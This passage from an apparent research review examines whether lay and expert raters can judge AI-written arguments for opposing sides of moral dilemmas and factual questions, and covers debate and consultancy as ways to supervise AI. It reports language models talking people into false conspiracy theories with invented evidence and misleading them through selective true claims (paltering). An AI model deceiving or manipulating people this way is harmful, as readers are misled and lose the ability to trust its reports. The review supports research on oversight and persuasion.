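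If 50 had been the threshold for approval, the average rater would have approved only the altruistic side, so raters were not simply approving everything GPT-4o wrote. But their ratings may reflect an opinion they already held about selfishness, and the selfish advice still had an effect despite its lower ratings.

The second experiment showed this more directly, because 490 people answered a single dilemma before and after reading advice on it. They rated the chatbot higher when its advice was altruistic, but selfish advice changed their answers more, by an average of 22.2 points compared with 14.8. This may be partly because people started much closer to the altruistic end of the scale and had less room to move towards it. The changes may also be larger than usual, because Landes and colleagues chose dilemmas on which advice had worked in the first experiment. Even so, a panel may be persuaded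 by the side it rates much lower.

The same experiment tested whether people were relying on the chatbot's reputation. Before the dilemma, some participants asked it for help and received absurd answers, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through interpretive dance and potted plants. They rated its advice far lower than people who received sensible answers did, but its later moral advice swayed both groups about equally.

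In the third experiment, 663 people read a recommendation to make the selfish choice. One version gave good reasons, another gave no reasons and only restated the situation, and a third gave ridiculous reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. Good reasons did not move people detectably further than no reasons, while ridiculous reasons pushed them about seven points away from the selfish choice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel and colleagues' experiment on advice with and without arguments, had a matching result for good reasons.

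A poor argument made of sensible but irrelevant sentences is a harder control than one about sentient laptops, which raters can reject just by noticing that it is nonsense. In the third experiment, people rated the advice with good reasons higher and said it had made them rethink more, but it did not shift their views detectably further. Raters can therefore recognise better reasons without basing their views on them.

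Ratings can also depend on the moral theory behind the advice. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which people distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the best overall outcome. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries and found that they generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Their judgments still tended to move towards the AI's advice. If one argument in a both-sides test always appeals to outcomes and the other always appeals to duties, the ratings might therefore reflect distrust of utilitarians more than responses to the particular case.

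Longer exchanges can move people towards either duty-based or outcome-based ethics. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and rules and one that reasoned from overall outcomes. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed each one with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

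To separate the two kinds of moral thinking, the study compared cases in which a harmful act leads to the better outcome with similar cases in which it doesn't. Let *r*₁ be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm is not worth it, and *r*₂ the share they reject when it is. The method then calculates:

utilitarian inclination *U* = *r*₁ − *r*₂

deontological (duty-based) inclination *D* = *r*₂ / (1 − *U*)

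Someone who rejects 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8. The scores are separate, so a person can become more concerned with duties without becoming less concerned with outcomes.

In the first study, each chatbot strengthened the inclination it was built to express and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in duty-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but on these figures the duty-based difference had shrunk by about two-fifths. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

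A second study, with 274 Americans, tested for effects on political opinions. The duty-based chatbot strengthened people's duty-based inclination, and people with a stronger duty-based inclination were less willing to vote for each of 11 new policies, from legalising euthanasia to restricting firearms. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable indirect effect. This analysis relies partly on a correlation between moral inclination and policy views, so it is weaker evidence than the direct comparison between the chatbots. Still, it suggests that an argument about one dilemma can influence opinions that a rating form for that dilemma would not cover.

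### What the published experiments leave out

No published study appears to have run a full both-sides test on moral dilemmas. Landes and colleagues come closest, but in their first experiment people gave a single rating to the advice on all six dilemmas together, and they rated how good the advice was, not whether it was correct.

The missing ratings can't be inferred from attitude change, because an argument can shift the views of people who still reject its conclusion. The trolley experiments show that the majority verdict can follow the advice, so a panel might well approve both arguments in a footbridge pair. The trolley experiments don't show how often this would happen across the questions people bring to chatbots.

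The studies also used older models. The experiments by Landes and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, and the one comparing age groups, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Ikeda and the 2023 trolley study used earlier models. More capable models may write stronger arguments for either side, but if people mostly defer to any advice that seems good enough, stronger arguments might change little.

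### Choosing between experts who disagree

A developer who doubts lay ratings could recruit ethicists instead, although Knowledge at Wharton reports that ethics professors and clergy could not tell whether AI advice was more or less useful than Appiah's. The developer would first have to decide which ethicists to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice needs experts because he or she doesn't know enough to settle the disputed question directly.

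Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of the two experts, including any credentials they have awarded
- signs of bias or self-interest
- each expert's record of being right in the past

Novices find it hard to judge between two experts by their arguments, because the arguments often rest on claims that only specialists can assess. Goldman suggests that a novice may still learn something indirectly, for example by noticing that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. But he recognises that quick, fluent replies can come from practice at debating instead of knowledge of the subject.

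The number of experts on each side can also be misleading. Suppose one ethicist has concluded that the nurse ought to report the medication error, and a second agrees. On Goldman's analysis, the second opinion adds evidence only if the second ethicist is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A student who always agrees with a teacher therefore adds no evidence. If the second ethicist would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, the second opinion multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the nurse ought to report the error. Ten ethicists who studied under the same professor could therefore provide little more evidence than one.

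Goldman is more hopeful about track records. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that we lack a comparable independent way of checking whose moral judgments are accurate. A hospital could test an ethicist's factual claim that error reporting reduces later mistakes, but not the ethicist's judgment that preventing those mistakes matters more than keeping a promise.

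A rater in a both-sides test faces a harder version of Goldman's problem. The same model wrote both arguments, so its credentials, biases and past record give no reason to prefer one to the other. The rater may also not know what anyone else thinks. That leaves only the arguments, and the model may have been equally fluent on both sides. An ethicist should be better placed than a novice to assess them, but that doesn't show that ethicists' judgments are more dependable.

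### Order effects in professional philosophers

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested part of that question in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), comparing 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. Participants judged pairs of scenarios presented in varying order. Some pairs contrasted harming someone as a means with harming someone as a side effect, as the footbridge and switch dilemmas do. Others contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions, or people who were equally careless but, by luck, caused different results.

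People who saw a footbridge-style case first were more likely to judge it morally equivalent to a switch-style case than people who saw the switch-style case first, even though the order should not affect whether the two acts are morally different. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be.

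Judging cases differently depending on their order isn't always an error, because the first case may alert someone to a consideration that they then apply to the second. This defence is weaker for the general principles, because the philosophers all judged those after seeing both cases and so had the same information whichever case came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), added a well-known framing problem. In the original version, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option. When they described the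 same outcomes as deaths, only 22% did.

The philosophers in the 2015 study were no less susceptible to framing or order than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about different ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. Familiarity with the problems, a settled prior opinion, and claimed expertise on the issues did not reduce them either. The last finding matters for an ethicist panel because a developer would probably try to recruit people who had already thought hard about the dilemmas.

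### Replies in defence of philosophical expertise

Timothy Williamson argued in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011) that training in philosophy probably improves how people handle thought experiments, and that critics would need evidence to show otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later supplied some, but only for a few famous kinds of case.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (2015), Regina Rini objects to testing philosophers on familiar cases. Unlike someone reading the trolley problem for the first time, a philosopher who has taught it for years may be recalling earlier judgments or theoretical commitments, so the answers may reveal little about how well philosophers judge new cases. This is a good reason to test experts on unfamiliar dilemmas. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results, though, because someone reporting a settled view should give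 the same answer whichever order the cases appear in.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested a wider range of biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), comparing expert ethicists with lay people on five well-known ones. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though the ethicists had a slight advantage in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that the results still don't support the usual defence of philosophical expertise, which assumes that experts are unlikely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

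Demaree-Cotton's point that occasional inconsistency doesn't make judgments unreliable overall applies here too. Ethicists who are swayed on one dilemma in five could still be the better panel if they judge the other four better than lay people do. But nobody can confirm that they do, because moral questions have no answer key to check their judgments against.

### What to expect from a panel of ethicists

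Given the order experiments, it is fairly safe to predict that the order in which ethicists read the two arguments may affect their ratings, even if they know the dilemma well and have time to think. Researchers should therefore vary the order for experts as they do for everyone else, even if the panel is confident or has specialist knowledge.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments don't show how often ethicists would approve both sides, because participants judged scenarios without reading arguments about them. An ethicist reading the case for keeping quiet about the medication error may notice that it gives no evidence for its assumption that staff would start hiding their mistakes. Noticing such gaps could make ethicists less likely to approve weak arguments, even if it doesn't protect them from order effects. But philosophy teachers often give high marks to well-argued essays whose conclusions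 they reject, so an ethicist asked whether advice is "good" may approve both sides more readily than a lay person would. It is therefore especially important to ask ethicists separately whether the advice is correct.

Like lay raters, ethicists may approve of only one of two opposing arguments because of a view they already hold. For ethicists, that view may be a whole moral theory, so researchers should recruit them from rival schools of thought.

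Suppose a lay panel approves both arguments on 60 of 100 dilemmas, one on 30 and neither on 10, while an ethicist panel approves both on 20, one on 70 and neither on 10. If every dilemma has exactly one correct side, between 40% and 60% of the arguments the lay panel approves support the correct side. For the ethicists, the range is 18% to 82%, because they approve only one side on 70 dilemmas and could be right or wrong on all of them. They could therefore be much more or much less accurate than the lay panel. A low rate of approving both sides would show that the model cannot persuade the ethicists of whichever side it argues, but we would still need some other reason to think that ethicists tend to be right before trusting the sides they approve.

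## What happens when one side is known to be false

On moral dilemmas, a both-sides test puts bounds on how accurate a panel's approval can be, but it can't show where the panel falls within them. Factual questions have known answers. If a model argues first that the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball and then that it would be rougher, researchers can look up which side is correct. They can then measure the approval rates for correct sides (*p*) and incorrect sides (*q*) separately and compare them.

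The truth advantage is how much more persuasive arguments for true conclusions are than arguments for false ones. Such an advantage is plausible because true claims usually have more and better evidence, and someone defending a falsehood is more likely to contradict themselves. But this helps readers only if they can tell real evidence from invented evidence, and a language model can write both fluently. If people barely favour the true side of a factual question, it is harder to believe that their approval identifies the right side of a moral dilemma.

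### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A language model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, with the side chosen at random, and participants rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was usually arguing for a false claim.

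Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants started at about 55 on average, so the two groups finished at roughly 69 and 43, each on the side the model had been told to defend. The group that heard arguments for the theory was almost always the one misled, whereas on a moral dilemma nobody could say which group had been.

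Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). They said the model arguing for the theory was more collaborative and told them more that they had not heard before. They saw the two models as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theories and fell by 12.9 when it argued against them, and participants again rated the arguments for the theories higher. However, in the paper's combined analysis of all four studies, the model arguing against the theories got the better overall evaluation. That result is hard to reconcile with the first two studies and with the statement in the paper's discussion that participants preferred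 the misleading model. The higher ratings for the false side are therefore less certain than the changes in belief.

The choice of theories may also explain those ratings. Everyone had picked a theory they found partly credible, so a model that argued for it agreed with something they half believed, while a model that argued against it told them they were mistaken. Costello and colleagues suggest this is one reason the model arguing against the theory seemed more adversarial. If people had half believed something true, such as a real cover-up, the same preference for agreement could have helped the true side. Researchers could separate the two influences by adding true claims that participants half believe and checking whether arguments for those also get higher ratings.

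Large changes in belief were also more often towards the truth, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who read arguments against their theory, but in only 7% of those who read arguments for it. The model persuaded many people that a false theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost completely. False beliefs were also easy to correct. Participants whom the model had misled then learned that it might have used false information, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This isn't a fair test of hearing both sides, though, because they knew by then that the first model had probably deceived them.

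### What a truthfulness instruction changes

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among 818 participants, arguments for the theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them lowered it by 11.0, about as much as before.

Part of this gap arose because the model sometimes didn't argue for its assigned side. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and it often argued against the theory by presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model complied and would also have complied if told to promote the theory, the gap shrank to about three points, which was only just statistically significant. As with any refusal, conversations in which the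 model didn't argue for the theory aren't evidence that readers saw through a false argument.

When the model did comply, it could still mislead people with few false statements. Under the truthfulness instruction, 5.9% of its checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 22.8% in Study 2. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theories raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three studies. A model can mislead with accurate claims by listing the odd details of an event and leaving out their ordinary explanations. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering, and checking the statements one by one won't reveal it.

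Study 4 compared four of the most advanced models at the time, with 1,272 participants. The models kept their usual safeguards, but their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against one. For Grok 4, the figures were 20.9 and 18.5. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive on the true side, raising belief by 16.1 points and lowering it by 25.3. Across these three models, arguing the true side was not consistently more persuasive.

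By contrast, when GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and openly refused in 16%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. This is good news about GPT-5.2, but it is weak evidence of whether the people who talked with it could resist a falsehood, since most of them hardly encountered one.

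Study 4 also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. The difference between true and false sides was much larger in what people would post than in what they privately believed. After arguments against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After arguments for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no detectable increase.

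The gap remained even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false, perhaps because doing so could damage their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a rating form could ask raters both whether they think the advice is correct and whether they would repeat it publicly.

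### Questions with a correct answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions on which participants might begin on either the true or the false side. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% right.

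Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for an assigned answer. To give the adviser a track record, the researchers had it argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the experiment. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched answers.

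In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the last question was one they felt unsure about. On that question, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, 128 other students got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Giving four wrong answers had not reduced the adviser's influence, even though students rated the always-wrong adviser as making more mistakes (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one).

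The adviser had a harder task in Experiment 3, which had 420 students. The last question was one the student had already answered correctly with great confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer whatever its record. Without feedback, 48% of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 38% did so when it had been right in all four. That difference was not significant, so it isn't evidence that unreliable advisers are more persuasive. With feedback, 21% gave up their answer when the adviser had been wrong, and 67% did so when it had been right.

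Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. Across all conditions, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment, by contrast, adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice made no detectable difference to its influence. The model could answer objections in conversation, which isn't possible in a single piece of written advice. People may also rely more on an argument when they believe it can settle the question.

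Jones and colleagues tested whether a language model is more persuasive when its answer is true. They combined 677 conversations, drawn from all four experiments, in which the model disagreed with the participant, leaving out those in which the model's track record would have confused the comparison. Participants switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% of the time when it was false.

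If we count adopting an answer as approval, these figures give a *p* of 0.81, a *q* of 0.71 and an *S* of 1.52. Someone who had no answer key and knew only *S* could say that precision was between 34% and 66%. With equal numbers of true and false arguments, it was actually 0.81/1.52, or 53%. The calculation covers only people who began on the other side, but for them, being persuaded was little better than a coin toss as a sign that the argument was right.

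The advantage depended on how confident people were initially. The table gives the researchers' estimates and the precision calculated from them in the same way.

| Initial confidence | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 56% |

Almost all the advantage came from confident people who were right, because they were harder to talk out of their answers. Confident people who were wrong changed their answers nearly as often as those who were less sure. Confidence was a poor guide to who was right, which is a drawback of recruiting only confident raters. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

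The advantage also appeared only when people could discuss the answer. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, students switched to true answers 81% of the time and to false ones 48% of the time. With the one-line message, the figures were 25% and 32%. So arguments seem to help people recognise the truth when they know enough to test what the adviser tells them.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. The human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and of false ones 33% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference just short of statistical significance. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected themselves, perhaps because people find it hard to lie convincingly. Jones and colleagues also suggest that a stronger persuader may be able to make any case convincing,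 so the advantage of arguing for the truth could shrink as models improve.

Even the advantage the researchers found may not be due to truth. The true answer was usually also the one the model would have given unprompted, and Carro and colleagues found that models persuaded a judge more often when they argued for their own view. The models also sometimes abandoned their assigned side, in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. When the researchers removed these conversations from the combined sample, the overall advantage fell just below statistical significance, although its link with confidence remained. The participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right, and people with more at stake might have been more careful.

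### Arguments about plausible and implausible answers

In the experiments on conspiracy theories and reasoning questions, people often lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used questions on which almost everyone is an expert, taking 100 from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about everyday knowledge. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the test's correct answer was a bedroom.

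For each question, the researchers selected the correct answer and one wrong answer. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote a short argument that it was plausible and another that it was implausible. People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one argument or both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
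|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Everyday, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Everyday, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

An argument in favour raised the plausibility ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but, surprisingly, lowered those of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers start to doubt that it is obvious. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.8 points on the social questions and 1.9 on the everyday ones to about 1.0 on both.

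This is close to a both-sides test with an answer key, since people rated arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. On average, they still rated correct answers well above 3, which the scale labels "plausible", and wrong answers below it, so only the correct side would pass a threshold of 3 applied to the average ratings. The arguments weakened people's common-sense judgments but did not reverse them. The comparison is imperfect because different people gave the ratings without arguments, and because the correct answer here is the most plausible one, not a provable one.

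When people read both arguments, their ratings fell between those for either argument alone. The gap between correct and wrong answers was still only about 1.0 on the social questions. On the everyday questions it was about 1.5, so raters recovered some of the original difference. Reading the objections didn't bring people back to their first judgment. Correct answers lost about 0.7 points when people read both arguments, while wrong answers hardly changed. However, both arguments were about a single answer, and raters might behave differently when comparing arguments for rival answers.

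### Why arguments for the wrong side can rate well

One possible explanation is that people respond to how much evidence an argument seems to contain, and a model can supply plenty for either side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which models or humans tried to persuade people, mostly on British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once.

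The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These coached debaters still trailed the model by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the model to about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

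That restriction reduced speed, length and information together, so it doesn't prove that information made the difference. Earlier work also suggests that information matters, though. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes large experiments from 2025 in which factual richness affected a model's persuasiveness more than personalisation or scaling up the model did.

A model that is free to invent evidence can always produce more. In the first three conspiracy studies, each conversation contained about a dozen specific, checkable claims, and the typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes, which is too short for anyone to check them all. A reader who rates an argument's evidence highly may therefore be responding to names, dates and figures without knowing whether they are real.

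However, more information isn't always more persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by removing possible causes one at a time. The participants already believed a theory. An ordinary conversation reduced their belief by 10.9 points. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it told stories and appealed to people's feelings instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

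Other changes had no detectable effect. The conversations worked about as well when the researchers told people in advance that the model would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. Telling the model to be brief halved the number of words and cut factual claims by a third, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so brevity may have weakened the effect by less than that.

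Both findings make sense if people need a certain amount of relevant, specific evidence and gain little from more. Replies of 50 words may be too short to provide it, while 1,200 words over a conversation may be more than enough. This is only a possible explanation, since the two teams studied different topics. *Just the Facts* also tested only arguments against conspiracy theories, so it doesn't directly show what makes arguments for them persuasive.

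In a second experiment in the same paper, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Short written arguments, like those in a both-sides test, can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a chatbot conversation, at least when the model responds to what the reader believes. Because evidence is important, it makes sense to match the two arguments on the number of checkable claims as well as length.

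### What carries over to moral questions

A truthfulness instruction would help less with moral arguments because, as with an ethicist's track record, evidence can test only the factual claims, not judgments about what matters more. The instruction would stop the model from inventing a figure for hospital deaths, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give the nurse's promise. A model may be able to argue for the wrong side of a moral dilemma without making any false statements, by including everything in that side's favour and passing quickly over the rest, much as GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims.

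The link between confidence and truth is also hard to use when the right answer isn't known. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, confident people were less likely to change their minds if they were right than if they were wrong. Suppose researchers found that people who were sure the nurse should report held firm, while people who were equally sure she should keep quiet often changed their minds. That might be a sign that reporting is right, but a shared workplace rule or a better argument for reporting could produce the same pattern. Confidence also wouldn't help with unsure people, who followed true and false advice about equally often in the experiments.

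People are also unlikely to learn from experience which moral advice to trust. Participants became wary of a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers, but Jones and colleagues give interpersonal matters as an example of questions that are never decisively resolved.

However, models may have less influence over moral judgments than over answers to physics puzzles. Jones and colleagues suggest that their participants may have deferred to the model because the questions were factual and they had no emotional stake in the answers. But as with the panel of ethicists, a lower rate of persuasion wouldn't show that people can tell right conclusions from wrong ones.

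Asking whether raters would repeat the advice publicly has a similar problem. With conspiracy theories, people were more willing to post the true side, possibly because they feared looking foolish. With moral advice, the same caution might lead raters to repeat whatever their friends or employers approve of. Hospital staff, for example, might publicly recommend reporting, regardless of what they privately thought about the promise.

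Researchers can still use factual questions to test a panel before trusting its moral ratings, by giving it argument pairs on both factual and moral questions. If raters approve arguments for false answers nearly as often as arguments for true ones when evidence is available, there is little reason to expect them to do better on moral dilemmas. A good result would be less informative, because raters could get it by already knowing the answer or noticing a false statement, and neither would help them weigh a promise against a patient's safety. Researchers should therefore choose factual questions that the raters are unsure about and use only true statements in the arguments for the false answers.

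## Whether seeing both arguments helps raters choose correctly

Most of the people who accepted false claims in these experiments had heard only one side. One remedy is joint rating, which lets a rater check each argument against the other. For example, a rater reads in the case for keeping quiet about the medication error that the shaken colleague will check every dose. The rater also reads in the case for reporting that the chart may be confusing, and a confusing chart can mislead even a careful nurse.

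Raters who see both arguments together often have to choose which conclusion is correct. They then can't approve both arguments, so the both-approved rate is zero whatever they think. The useful measure is instead how often they choose the correct side, which requires an answer key.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have compared separate and joint rating on questions with known answers, to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is right about half the time, and the judge then decides which answer is correct. This is a both-sides test with separate rating. In a debate, the rating is joint because the judge hears the case for both answers.

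In a consultancy, judges are right when they accept a correct side, which they do at rate *p*, or reject an incorrect one, which they do at rate 1 − *q*. If half the consultants are right,

accuracy = (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2

Discrimination, *p* − *q*, is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 75% gives a discrimination of 50 percentage points, and an accuracy of 50%, which is chance, gives zero. The same formula works for debates, because a judge who accepts one side rejects the other.

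### Questions about stories the judges had not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers, most of them student debaters at New York University, could read the story and show the judge short verified quotes from it. The judge saw only the arguments and the quotes. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

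Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies in which the judge chose the wrong answer and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quote.

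Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 was the adviser. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. In the consultancies, they were right more often when the AI argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), so *p* was 0.74 and *q* only 0.13. GPT-4 defended false answers badly, and judges who caught it lying could tell which side it was on. When judges caught no lie, they often remained suspicious and rejected a correct answer. This result is from 2023, and in the later experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 talked people into false answers 63% of the time.

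*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but made the AI advisers more persuasive. The adviser wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. With these advisers, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% without help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a finished transcript, so written arguments may be enough for a joint rating.

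Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive advisers, using a language model as the judge. They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge chose the adviser's answer, whether or not it was right. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The models already argued well for correct answers, so selecting their most convincing arguments mainly helped consultants who were wrong. In debates, the same selection helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one.

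If this pattern holds for people and for moral questions, approval of a single argument will become weaker evidence that it is correct as models get better at winning approval. But the debaters arguing for the correct answer could quote the story, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a debater could invent events that supported the wrong answer.

### Claims on which judges had opinions

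Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued the cases, with access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

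Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge initially agreed. If we count a judge's final answer as approval of the side it matches, these results show how an ordinary both-sides test would have turned out. The bottom row is calculated from the numbers of sessions.

| Judge's first answer | Approved the consultant's side when it was right | Approved the consultant's side when it was wrong |
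|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 90% | 81% |
| Opposite to the consultant's | 75% | 51% |
| All sessions | 84% | 63% |

The approval rates add up to an *S* of 1.47. Without an answer key, researchers could say only that precision was between 32% and 68%. The actual precision, with equal numbers of right and wrong arguments, was 57%.

Much of that small advantage came from the judges' initial answers. Before the consultation, 62% of judges agreed with consultants assigned to argue for the right answer, and 39% agreed with those assigned the wrong one. The consultation raised agreement by 22 points in the first group and 24 in the second. Judges who initially disagreed with the consultant were more likely to switch if the consultant's answer was right. But most initial answers were right, so consultants arguing for a wrong answer had more judges to convert.

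Debate made judges with mainstream views less likely to be talked out of correct answers, which happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges improved after both, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words, and no hidden text contained the answer. The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but only 92 judged a debate on their own and only 80 judged a consultancy.

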